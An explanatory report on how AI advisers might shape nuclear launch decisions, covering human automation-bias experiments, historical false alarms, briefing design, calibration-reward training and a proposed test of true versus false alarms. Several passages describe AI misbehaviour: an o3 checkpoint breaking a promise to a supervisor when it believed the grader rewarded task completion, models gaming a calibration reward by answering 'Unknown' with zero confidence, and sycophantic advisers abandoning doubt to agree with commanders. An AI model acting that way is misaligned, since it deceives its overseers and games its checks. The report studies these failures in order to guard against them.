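Among people whose AI had been reliable until then, 31.4 per cent launched, compared with 8.8 per cent of those without AI and 9.1 per cent of those who had seen the AI badly overstate the risk in an earlier crisis. In a sample of 113, these percentages correspond to 11 people out of 35, 3 out of 34 and 4 out of 44. The effect is large, but it depends on about eight more people launching than would have at the other groups' rates.

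Across all five crises, participants tended to strike once they put the chance of an attack above roughly 61 per cent. The threshold formula implies that they were treating a mistaken war as only about one and a half times as bad as failing to strike first. The AI's estimate of 67 per cent was just above that threshold, so anyone who simply believed it would have had a reason to strike. Because the AI always gave its estimate and its recommendation together, the experiment can't show which of them made participants more likely to strike, or whether an adviser that gave only the estimate would have been safer.

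There are other reasons to be cautious about these results. About two-thirds of the participants said they had no relevant expertise, and they were deciding whether to strike first based on a forecast, rather than whether to respond to a reported launch. No group received the same advice from a human analyst, who might have been just as convincing. Real officers would probably be more careful than people filling in a survey, but they might also have months of good experience with the system, rather than just four crises.

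Encouragingly, after people saw the AI make one bad estimate, their launches returned to the level without AI. But the experiment didn't test what they would do if the AI they now distrusted was right about a real attack. They may have learned to check its estimates, or just to ignore them.

The student also ran the experiment on two language models, ten times in each condition. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With advice from a reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. In five of those nine launches, GPT-3.5's explanation cited the indicators and did not mention the advice. Both models are long out of date, but a military that plans to have one model check another should still find out whether the second is just repeating the first.

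### Cadets and civilians

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians of similar age who had been to university. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then usually offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

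| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer, well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Changed answer, AI adviser | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed answer, human adviser | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, easier rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |

The paper gives two sets of rates for changing answers, but in both, cadets changed theirs a little over half as often as civilians. About half of the AI's advice was wrong, so the error rates in the last row roughly double if we count only the rounds with wrong advice. After adjustment for skill and other differences, those rates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

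The civilians scored 52 per cent in practice, about what guessing between two answers would achieve, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. But the cadets still made fewer errors after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores. The researchers suggest that military training may explain the gap. The survey dates may also help explain it, because the civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many more people had used a chatbot and seen it make things up.

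Cadets listened to an adviser described as well-tested almost twice as often as to one described as untested, and whether it was human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-placed trust. It would be in real life, but in the experiment the "well-tested" advisers were wrong just as often as the untested ones. A nuclear adviser will presumably come with a similar label. Nobody can test it on a real attack, so an officer who hears "extensively tested" should ask what it was tested on.

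The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 per cent of trials and civilians in 45 per cent. These figures are probably misleading, because they count anyone who kept their answer after receiving correct advice, apparently including people who were already right and agreed with the AI. If half of the cadets' 516 trials came with correct advice, the cadets would have "rejected" it nearly 90 per cent of the time, which is hard to believe of people who got 77 per cent right in practice. The study is therefore much better evidence about following bad advice than about refusing good advice.

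The civilians came from a larger survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used that survey to study how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. People who knew least about AI changed their answers on its advice an estimated 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those who knew most. The figures include both helpful and harmful changes, so they measure reliance rather than error.

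Horowitz and Kahn also found that people changed their answers more often when the task was hard, and less often if they had done well when they practiced. A president facing a first missile alarm has a very hard task and probably little practice, so is likely to rely heavily on the available advice.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats, mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. Kahn and colleagues use this as their example of algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

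According to the Navy's investigation, Aegis had recorded a climbing aircraft that was transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending and linked it to a military code. Their screens showed the altitude as a number, so somebody had to compare successive readings to see that the aircraft was climbing. The crew seem to have misread the system at least as much as they distrusted it.

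An adviser can be right and still fail if it leaves a frightened person to work out the decisive fact. On the Vincennes, a useful adviser would have said, "This aircraft is climbing, and its code is civilian," and immediately corrected any officer who then announced that it was descending. In the Patriot accidents of 2003, people trusted the machine too much. Telling crews to trust their equipment more would have helped on the Vincennes but made the Patriot accidents worse, and telling them to trust it less would have had the opposite effect.

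### Advice that people want to hear

In *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, Pogrebna and Paul (2026) suggest that the same person can make both mistakes. They ran a workshop for the European Leadership Network, a security policy organisation, in which analysts, former military advisers and technologists played a simulated nuclear crisis three times. The first round used ordinary intelligence and diplomacy. The second added deepfakes, AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruption. The third added software that flagged points where bias might enter the decision before the group discussed it, but the software made no recommendations.

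That makes the third round a rare trial of software that raises doubts without giving advice. Pogrebna and Paul publish no separate results for it, so their report doesn't show whether the flags changed any decisions. Every group also played the rounds in the same order, so any improvement might have come from practice.

The participants' comments are more informative. When the AI agreed with a group's expectations, people treated its output as support. "It confirmed what we were already thinking," one said. When it disagreed, they tended to set it aside. Few groups thought users would ask what the model assumed or how they would notice a mistake. People who were unsure of themselves might instead rely on it too much.

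This is a problem for an adviser that expresses doubt, because the commander who most needs to hear it is the one already convinced that an attack is under way. A sycophantic adviser would make the problem worse, since it might drop its doubt to agree with the commander. One participant also noted that a confident, low estimate of the chance of conflict could tempt leaders into riskier moves.

### Fifteen minutes as president

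The Nuclear Biscuit is a virtual-reality simulation in which the player is the US president during a reported missile attack. It has no AI adviser, so it gives some idea of what people do without one. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist, and Moritz Kütt, an arms-control researcher, built it. In late 2021 they tested it on Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security.

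Borger (2021), in *'15 minutes to save the world'*, describes playing the president in a simulated nuclear crisis. Sensors indicate with high confidence that 299 missiles are coming from Russia. A siren drowns out part of the briefing until the player thinks to order it turned off. A general warns that the country will lose all its land-based missiles if the president does not decide in time. The player receives three options on paper, and the mildest would kill between 5 million and 15 million Russians.

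In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, an interview with Weiner, Riles said that two-thirds of participants in the simulation launched, even when they had heard that the alarm might be false. More than 100 officials and experts tried the simulation at the Munich Security Conference in 2020. The neuroscientist Moran Cerf said in an interview in The New European, *The brain and the bomb*, that the vast majority of them launched, many within five minutes, although they had 15 and nothing to gain by being early. Weiner told Borger that some people seemed to pick an option just to get it over with.

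These figures come from interviews rather than a published analysis, although Weiner and Kütt (*Nuclear Biscuit*, 2025) have deposited transcripts of the sessions for other researchers. The two-thirds figure also has no comparison group that heard nothing about a false alarm, so it doesn't show that mentioning one had no effect. Participants also face quite a lot of pressure in the simulation. At one point an aide asked Borger how the president could face the country after failing to respond.

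Borger refused all three options on the paper and ordered a strike only after the first missiles had landed and officers had confirmed the attack. Weiner later tested whether refusal should be a listed option, in a survey experiment described in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. More people chose not to launch when the list included "don't launch", and some of them would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. They could have refused even if the option wasn't listed, but apparently it didn't occur to them.

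The other options on the list also affect how people judge each one. For *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), the psychologist Paul Slovic and others asked 2,957 Americans about an imaginary ground war with Iran. Participants first chose between continuing the war and a nuclear strike that would kill either 100,000 or 2 million civilians. Later they saw all three choices together. The smaller strike looked less terrible next to the larger one and gained support, including from people who had at first rejected any strike. The Nuclear Biscuit's heaviest option, which would kill 30 million to 45 million people, could similarly make 5 million deaths look moderate.

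Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, want "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page as the strike options, in the same format. An AI adviser that lists options should include these two in the same way, whichever of the four views its designers hold. Omitting the option to wait tilts the choice towards launching, and a president entitled to wait should be able to see that option on the page.

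### Putting doubt into words

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst who had approved the phrase, meant a probability of about 65 per cent. When he asked the colleagues who had approved it with him what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. The adviser should therefore give a number, because a president could take "possible" or "likely" to mean very different odds from the ones it meant.

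But a number on its own is also dangerous, as the 67 per cent in the thesis experiment suggests. Participants in the European workshop worried that leaders would treat a model's estimate as objective truth, and that clear graphics would make it look more rigorous than it was. The adviser should give a reason and a range with the number, and say which part of the estimate is a guess. It could also state both probabilities, such as "5 per cent attack, 95 per cent false alarm", since people may react differently to each.

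The order of the adviser's points probably matters too. Participants in the workshop said that first impressions shape how everyone reads later data, and that groups tend to dismiss alternatives once they have settled on an explanation. If "missile attack" comes first, "a fault is possible" sounds like a formality. The adviser should therefore begin by saying how well confirmed the alarm is.

The adviser should name the next observation that could settle the matter and say when to expect it. Telling a frightened person that "radar should detect any missiles by minute 12" gives them a reason to use the time they have, which "uncertain" alone does not. Some of the people who launched within five minutes in Munich might have waited if they had known what to wait for. If no such observation will arrive before the deadline, as with a missile from a nearby submarine, the adviser must say so.

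### A briefing for 1983

Suppose an AI adviser had been in the Serpukhov-15 bunker with only the data that Petrov had. The siren went off at about 00:15, it is now a few minutes later, and officers will pass the adviser's words up the chain by phone. A poor briefing might run:

> Missile attack. Five launches from the United States. Reliability of the report: highest. Probability of attack: 90 per cent. A technical fault remains possible. Options: full retaliation or limited retaliation.

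A better one, with percentages that are only illustrations, might run:

> This alarm is unconfirmed. One satellite system reports five launches, and no other type of sensor can check this yet. Ground radar shows nothing, but it could not detect missiles this early. The staff watching the satellite's images see no missile. Five missiles would be a strangely small attack. The system is new, and I don't know how often it is wrong. I put the chance of a real attack at about 5 per cent. If you have a separate reason to expect an attack tonight, it could be 30 per cent. Radar should detect any missiles by 00:30, before a launch order would have to go out. If it does, the attack is very probably real. If the radars are working and show nothing, this is very probably a false alarm. You can wait for the radar, put forces on alert, or fire now.

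The poor briefing is mostly accurate, since the system did report five launches and the computer did give them its highest rating. But the briefing presents that rating as a probability of attack, omits that the evidence comes from a single source, and includes no option to wait.

The better briefing takes about a minute to read aloud, and much of it would be lost as it was passed on over several phone calls. Its first two sentences therefore have to convey the main point on their own. A general who hears only "unconfirmed alarm, one satellite system" still has the main point. The part of the poor version most likely to reach the general is "missile attack, 90 per cent".

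Nobody has compared these two briefings in an experiment. The second also depends on whether Petrov's superiors would wait about ten minutes without an answer, and some of them might have preferred a confident wrong one.

### When doubt becomes routine

NORAD held 255 conferences on possible threats in 1983, about five a week. If an adviser had opened every one with "unconfirmed alarm", it would have been accurate each time, but officers would probably have stopped listening within a month. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that offers some indirect evidence for this. It found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. People may stop checking a system's answers because they have been right for so long, and a long run of harmless alarms could well lead them to ignore its doubts in the same way.

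After hundreds of false alarms, officers may start to hear "unconfirmed" as "false" and miss a real attack, even though the adviser reported it correctly. The adviser cannot solve this by sounding more worried about some alarms than the evidence justifies. In the first ten minutes, before radar can detect anything, a real attack and a good imitation of one may produce the same data, so an honest adviser would describe both in the same words.

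The adviser's doubts would be more useful if they were specific to the alarm, such as "the count went from 2 to 200 in seconds" rather than "sensor errors are possible," which is true of every alarm. The adviser could also record trivial events in a written log and save spoken warnings for the few that reach senior people. When a doubt is resolved, it should tell officers the outcome, so that they learn how often each kind of doubt is justified. Officers' exercises should include unconfirmed alarms that turn out to be real, because they will see only false ones in ordinary service.

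### Whether the adviser should persuade

An adviser built on a current model could persuade as well as report. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Nobody knows whether these results would carry over to a president with six minutes to decide, but it would be unwise to assume they wouldn't.

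There is a serious case for using that ability. If most people in a simulation launch even after hearing that the alarm may be false, then calmly stating the evidence may not be enough to outweigh a general's warning that the missiles in the silos are about to be destroyed. Anyone who thinks a mistaken nuclear war is the worst possible outcome might want the adviser to argue as hard as it can for waiting.

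Persuasion works whether or not the adviser is right. If a model could argue equally well for either conclusion, the president learns nothing about the missiles from its eloquence. The president also has no time to check the argument. A model that is good at talking people out of launching could probably also talk them into it after a bad sensor reading or an enemy's tampering. A president who knew that the adviser was built to persuade would have reason to discount it even when its evidence was good.

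The adviser should make its advice hard to misunderstand, but it should not try to win the argument. It can repeat a decisive fact that people have missed, or contradict a general who says the radar has confirmed an attack when it hasn't. It should not appeal to fear, pride or the president's place in history, even to prevent a launch. A developer could test this by reversing the evidence and checking whether the adviser argues for the opposite conclusion with the same restraint.

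No wording is completely neutral, though. In the thesis experiment, just a single number and a plain recommendation raised the launch rate by about 23 percentage points. Presidents should therefore see the briefing format in peacetime, object to anything they find slanted, and practise with it. Borger reports that the Nuclear Biscuit's researchers found no evidence that any president except Jimmy Carter took part in realistic drills.

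Cerf proposed a stranger solution in the interview with The New European. New presidents would spend half a day making hundreds of choices in war games, and engineers would train a model until it could predict those choices. In a crisis, the president could check what the model would choose. Its answer might be very persuasive, and would at least remind a frightened president how certain they had wanted to be, when calm, before firing. But the model would have no more information than the president about whether the missiles were real.

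## Training an adviser to be calibrated, watchful and firm

An adviser giving the better of the two briefings in that Soviet bunker would have to give an honest probability based on thin evidence, notice which checks were missing, and repeat both to a general who wanted a yes. Developers can encourage this with rewards, simulated alarms, written principles and instructions. Most of the published evidence comes from small models answering trivia and mathematics questions. It shows fairly clearly how some rewards backfire, but it reveals much less about how a trained adviser would handle a missile alarm.

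### Rewarding honest probabilities

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the developer adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. For reasoning tasks, the grader is usually a program that gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else. Suppose the evidence in an exercise supports a 30 per cent chance of attack. "False alarm" will be right 70 per cent of the time, "attack" 30 per cent of the time, and "nobody can tell yet" never. On average, the model scores highest by answering "false alarm" without expressing any doubt. If the chance of attack were 51 per cent, it would score highest by answering "attack" with the same certainty.

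*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of grading helps explain why models state falsehoods with confidence. Students guess in an exam that takes no marks off for wrong answers, and models learn to do the same. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know". For *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), Ma, Wen and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, with right-or-wrong rewards. Its average confidence on competition mathematics rose from about 88 to over 98 per cent, and it became more overconfident.

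A reward based on the Brier score removes the incentive to bluff. Let p be the true chance of attack given the evidence, and q the chance that the adviser states. Its expected loss is:

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

The adviser cannot change the first term on the right, which reflects how uncertain the situation is. The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the adviser always minimizes its expected loss by reporting its probability honestly.

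The squaring matters. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests a simpler penalty, the plain gap between confidence and outcome.

If the true chance is 30 per cent, an honest adviser would lose 0.42 on average under that rule, while one that claimed zero would lose only 0.30. A model trained on the rule would learn to round every probability to 0 or 100 per cent.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) gave a model one point for a correct answer and subtracted the Brier loss on its stated confidence. They trained it on questions whose answers depended on two paragraphs mixed in with irrelevant ones. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model had to notice when evidence was missing.

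| Training | Accuracy | Binned error, same kind of question | Binned error, other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The gain on familiar questions is large, but on unfamiliar ones, confidence and accuracy still differed by about 21 percentage points on average. A real attack would be very unfamiliar. The trained model wrote a short analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence as a number. When the researchers told it to skip the analysis, the error on familiar questions rose to 0.09, but the replies were less than half as long. A buyer with a tight time limit might accept the larger error.

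Researchers disagree about whether rewarding calibration reduces accuracy. Damani and colleagues proved that their reward is highest for a model that is both as accurate as possible and honest about its confidence. Ma and colleagues found that the same reward noticeably reduced accuracy in mathematics. Both can be right, because the proof describes the result of perfect training. An overconfident model may have trouble reaching that result because the adjustments that raise its accuracy tend to raise its confidence too. Ma and colleagues instead reward the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, which cut Qwen3-8B's binned error from 0.435 to 0.128 and kept the accuracy of ordinary training. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence that a model states during its reasoning, which might suit an adviser that has to say how sure it is of each sensor reading.

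### A reward for answering badly

A badly weighted calibration reward can teach a model to give wrong answers. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell almost to zero, because it could get a perfect calibration score by giving an answer such as "Unknown" and stating zero confidence in it.

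Adding a point for correct answers helps only if the point is large enough relative to the Brier loss. If that loss is multiplied by k, an honest answer with chance p of being right scores p − k × p × (1 − p) on average. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence scores 0. When k is 1, the honest answer averages p², so it never does worse than the deliberately wrong one. When k is 2, its average is negative if p is below a half, so the deliberately wrong answer scores better. As this predicts, doubling k cut the small model's accuracy on the hardest questions in one set from 20 to under 10 per cent. On the easiest questions, accuracy fell from 63 to 53 per cent.

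This trick works only when a model can choose the answer whose confidence the grader scores. A missile adviser should instead state the probability of attack, which it cannot change by answering badly. The Brier score alone is then a sound reward, though the adviser can still score well by saying very little.

### Simulated alarms

Trainers have no real attacks to use, but they can simulate thousands. For each simulation, they would choose what is really happening, such as an attack, a missile test or nothing, and generate what each working sensor would show minute by minute. Then they would corrupt some of the data. They could copy faults from history, such as a test scenario that reaches the display but not the sensors, a chip that turns zeros into 2s, or sunlight on high clouds. They could also freeze a radar feed or run two displays from one broken computer. As each new piece of data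 arrived, the adviser would state the probability of an attack and name anything that looked wrong.

Some real attacks in the exercises need to include broken sensors too, and some false alarms need to have no visible fault. Otherwise the model can learn to treat a fault as a sign that there is no attack, and an enemy could get a real attack dismissed by jamming one radar first.

In a simulator, unlike in history, the trainers decide how often each event and fault occurs, so they can often calculate the correct probability for an exercise and grade the adviser against that. This grade is less noisy than one based on the outcome, since an alarm with a 30 per cent chance of being an attack always turns out to be either an attack or not. But a simulator contains only the faults that somebody thought of, and serious false alarms have tended to have new causes. The experiment with missing paragraphs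 gives some hope that a model can learn to notice gaps in its evidence, though it doesn't show that a model trained on known faults would recognise a new one.

### Correcting for the base rate

Suppose there is one attack for every 1,000 false alarms in real service. If the training exercises use the same ratio, an adviser that always puts the probability of attack at zero has an average Brier loss of only about 0.001, and even perfect detection could lower the loss by no more than that. Training would then do very little to teach the model what an attack looks like, and the model could easily end up calling every alarm false.

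Trainers can avoid this by making half the simulated alarms real. An adviser that always states zero then loses 0.5 on average, so detecting attacks pays. But the model also learns that attacks are common, and somebody has to correct for this afterwards, using the same odds rule as for a new alarm:

odds in service = odds stated × (ratio of real to false alarms in service ÷ ratio in training)

If the adviser gives a probability of 90 per cent, its stated odds are 9 to 1. The ratio was 1 to 1 in training but is 1 to 1,000 in service, so the odds in service are 9 to 1,000, or about 0.9 per cent.

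| Adviser's answer, trained on half real attacks | One attack per 1,000 false alarms | One attack per 10 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9% | 47% |
| 99% | 9% | 91% |
| 99.9% | 50% | 99% |
| 99.99% | 91% | 99.9% |

The last two rows show how sensitive the correction is to small differences. A probability of 99.9 per cent in training corresponds to an even chance of attack in service, while 99.99 per cent corresponds to a 91 per cent chance. No ordinary calibration score would pick up a difference that small in training. To learn it, a model would need many thousands of exercises, with false alarms that closely resemble the ones it will meet in service.

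The rarity of nuclear attacks can also be corrected for twice. A language model learns in training that such attacks are rare, and its answer may already allow for this. If it gives 0.9 per cent and software then applies the correction again, the result is about 0.0009 per cent, and people could dismiss a real attack as a false alarm. The ratio of real to false alarms already takes account of the alarm having sounded, so multiplying it by the satellite's likelihood ratio would count the alarm twice.

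The safest approach is probably to state the base rate in every exercise and vary it widely. Training would then reward the model for estimating a 90 per cent chance that an alarm is real when told that half of alarms are, and a 0.9 per cent chance when given the same data but told that about one in a thousand is. In a crisis, officers could enter their own assumed base rate and see how much the answer depended on it.

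### Pressure in the exercises

Training for firmness can use the same simulator. Trainers run two continuations of the same alarm. In the first, a general demands confirmation three more times but offers no new evidence. In the second, working radar detects the missiles. The reward should favour an adviser that keeps its probability of an attack unchanged in the first case and raises it a lot in the second.

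The exercises could easily go wrong by making the generals mistaken too often. Suppose generals demand that the adviser confirm an attack in 90 per cent of the simulated false alarms but only 30 per cent of the real attacks. Their insistence then becomes evidence against an attack, with a likelihood ratio of one-third. An adviser that learned this pattern would lower its estimate of the probability of an attack from 30 to about 12 per cent merely because a general insisted. Generals in the exercises should therefore be right about as often as their information justifies, and some should press the adviser to dismiss a real attack.

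There is little evidence that this works. Ma, Zou and colleagues reduced the conflict between firmness and openness to evidence by training for both at once, but their experiments involved no alarms. The grading would also matter, because officers who rate conversations for helpfulness may give high marks to an adviser that agrees with them. A score based on the simulated facts would not depend on whether they enjoyed the conversation.

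### Written principles

Some developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude on 21 January 2026. It runs to 84 pages and combines a few fixed prohibitions with considerations for Claude to weigh, according to a University of Oxford (2026) commentary. Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution* that the text "directly shapes Claude's behavior", but that Claude might not always live up to it.

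OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The October 2025 edition, since revised, recommends limiting the damage from a model's mistakes by "controlling side effects", "expressing uncertainty" and "staying within bounds" (OpenAI, 2025). It also tells the model to ask clarifying questions where appropriate, which is roughly what an adviser should do when a general insists on an attack.

A useful principle would govern what the adviser says, such as "Do not call an attack confirmed until a second type of working sensor has detected it." Trainers could check thousands of simulated briefings against a rule that specific. Principles about side effects do not address the main problem, because the president, not the adviser, takes the irreversible action. General advice to be cautious is not much better, because it does not specify which choice is cautious.

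Neither document clearly covers a model built for a government. Anthropic wrote its constitution for "mainline, general-access Claude models" and says some specialised models don't fully fit it. That passage doesn't mention the military, but eWeek's *Anthropic Offers Moral AI Solution With 'Claude's Constitution'* refers to a "military deployment exception". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a formal framework for model behaviour, which doesn't settle whether it covers government models. The Oxford commentary notes that the US military used Claude for targeting in the war in Iran within weeks of the constitution's publication. A government buying an adviser should therefore ask which document, if any, the developer used to train that model.

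### Instructions at the time of use

The easiest method is to tell the model what to do when the shift starts. Elbaum and Panter tried this in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), using the war game in which Rivera and colleagues had shown that models escalate. One small model, Mistral-7B, played eight countries for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions. Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for moves such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. Elbaum and Panter ran each variation ten times.

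| Change | Reduction in average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Short summary of research on escalation | 8% |
| Instruction to balance objectives against risk | 28% |
| Less randomness in the model's output | 38% to 48% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 57% |

The added instructions were each under 50 words. With the de-escalation instruction, nuclear actions fell from about six across the ten games to none. The countries still became more aggressive as the game went on, but their score on the last day was 42 per cent lower than without the instruction.

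Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their evidence for this is thin, since they tested one small model with ten runs per variation, though they chose a model with little safety training as a hard test. A more basic problem is that the game scored only escalation, not whether an action was wise. An adviser told to think about de-escalation might lean towards waiting whether or not missiles were coming. Elbaum and Panter write that some escalation is desirable and that the aim should be to match the user's needs. If 50 words can make a model escalate less, a different 50 can presumably make it escalate more.

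Reducing randomness has a clearer benefit for an adviser, because five officers who ask the same question would be more likely to get the same answer. That answer could still be wrong, and reducing randomness would spoil estimates of confidence made by asking many times and counting how often each answer appears.

Instructions seem to do much less for calibration. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to analyse its uncertainty, its binned error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, compared with 0.03 for the model trained on the calibration reward. Instructions are better suited to things that change, such as tonight's test schedule, the current base rate or the president's decision threshold. Kalai and colleagues propose something similar for exams, in which each question would state the required confidence t and a wrong answer would lose t ÷ (1 − t) points,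 or nine points at a threshold of 90 per cent. One model could then serve presidents with different thresholds, if training had taught it to respond to the stated threshold.

### Learning what the grader likes

A model could score well on all of these rewards by learning to work out what the grader rewards, rather than learning the intended lesson. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because an honest model and a reward-seeking one behave identically as long as the grader rewards honesty.

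To separate them, the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader by training two copies on different sets of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other said that the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task finished. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, even though breaking the promise would let it finish its coding task.

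The researchers compared an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task finished, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader wanted honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. More reinforcement learning had apparently made the model's honesty depend more on what it believed the grader wanted.

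Released models do get safety training, and the increase was weaker or unclear on some of the other tasks. But the finding still matters for an adviser trained on simulated alarms, because a reward-seeking model could express well-calibrated doubt in every exercise only because the grader rewarded it. In a real alarm there is no grader, or the model may mistake the impatient general for one. More exercises of the same kind would not fix this, since the model already does well on them. Grading against the simulated facts helps because it brings pleasing the grader closer to being right, but it can't show which of the two the model is trying to do.

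### When a customer retrains the model

A military may want to train the adviser further on its own manuals, sensor formats and vocabulary, which could unintentionally weaken what the developer taught it. In an experiment by Damani and colleagues, rewarding a model only for correct answers on one kind of question raised its calibration error on other kinds from 0.40 to 0.46. A contractor who rewarded the adviser only for identifying missile types correctly could make it overconfident about attacks in the same way.

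Small amounts of training can have side effects too. In another experiment, Damani and colleagues first showed a model 500 worked examples of how to analyse its uncertainty. This improved its calibration, but its accuracy on unfamiliar subjects was 44 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for a version trained without the examples. They suspect the model forgot some of what it knew. Højmark and colleagues changed a model's honesty with documents that described only what other people wanted, not how a model should behave. Manuals that praise officers for prompt confirmation might conceivably shift an adviser's behaviour in the same indirect way.

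A developer can forbid retraining in the contract, or require that the simulated alarms be repeated after every change. It can also put some safeguards in ordinary software outside the model. That software can apply the base-rate correction, check whether the radars are working, and block the word "confirmed" from the display when only one type of sensor has reported. Retraining the model would not change that software, although the customer could still switch it off.

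## Testing an adviser on true and false alarms

A buyer has to find out whether an adviser can tell a real attack from a false alarm, however it was trained. Existing tests of AI models on nuclear decisions don't measure this, because Jensen and colleagues asked models for policy advice and Payne had them play national leaders. Replaying Cold War false alarms wouldn't be enough, since an adviser that called every alarm false would get a perfect score. The test proposed below combines methods from other fields, and nobody appears to have run it on missile alarms.

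### The same alarm, once real and once false

The test uses matched pairs, in which a simulator runs one alarm twice, once as a real attack and once as a false alarm. The adviser sees the same data both times except for the evidence that distinguishes the real attack from the false alarm. Suppose it is minute 13 of the crisis alarm used in earlier examples. A satellite has reported launches, and radar should by now be able to detect any missiles. The radar detects missiles in the real version and nothing in the false one. An adviser that gives the same answer both times has ignored the radar, even if each answer sounds sensible on its own.

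Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, built a test like this from everyday physics. One group of four questions asks whether to use a humidifier or an industrial dehumidifier in a room that is either very dry or dangerously wet. All four questions require the same knowledge of what the machines do and what the room needs, so a model can't score well just by approving of humidifiers. Missile alarms can come in fours too, if testers vary both what the radar reports and whether it is working:

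| Minute 13, crisis | Radar reports missiles | Radar reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Radar is working | 99.8% | 2% |
| Radar feed is replaying old data | 30% | 30% |

The percentages are the correct chances of attack under the earlier illustrative figures. A replayed feed gives no evidence either way, so the chance stays at the 30 per cent that the satellite alarm justified. The lower row shows whether an adviser has wrongly learned that silent radar or broken equipment means a false alarm.

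Testers would then vary the kind of fault, the time limit, the rank and insistence of the questioner, and the political situation. If a general demands confirmation, the wording should be the same for the true and false alarms of a pair, so that it gives no clue about which is real. Any difference between a calm run and a pressured run of the same alarm is then due to the pressure or to chance. Testers can measure the effect of chance by repeating the runs. They should test time limits in two versions, one that cuts the adviser's computing time and one that only adds urgent language.

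Political tension, however, should change the adviser's answer. If the briefing states that a crisis has made an attack a hundred times more likely, the adviser should raise its odds of an attack a hundredfold, but it should not call the alarm confirmed because of tension alone.

Combining five faults, three time limits, three ranks, two levels of insistence and two levels of tension gives 180 versions of each pair, or 360 conversations. A language model can complete these quickly, but 360 variations on one story provide much less evidence than 360 separate stories.

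### New versions of 1979 and 1983

Current models' training data includes Petrov's story, so a model shown five launches reported by a new satellite system one September night may call the alarm false only because Petrov's was. Changing the names and the date would not disguise the story much, so testers should change the evidence, and sometimes make the alarm real. In one version, a recently launched satellite reports seven missiles when the sun is positioned so that reflected light could fool its sensors, and at minute 12 a working radar detects seven objects on matching paths. An adviser that keeps insisting on reflected sunlight is repeating Petrov's conclusion without taking the radar evidence into account.

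Testers can reverse the 1979 alarm in the same way. In both versions, the display shows a mass attack while engineers are running a simulation on a connected computer. Working satellites and radars show nothing in the false version, but in the real one they show the attack, and the simulation is a coincidence. Testers could also include the original stories for comparison. If the adviser does far better on those than on the altered ones, its good record on the historical cases comes mostly from memory.

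### Discernment and timidity

An adviser that always answers "no attack" is right about every false alarm but misses every real attack. *GeoContext* (2026) points out the same problem in tests of whether models can verify a location. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people notice faint signals, deals with this by separately measuring how well someone distinguishes a signal from noise and how readily they report a signal.

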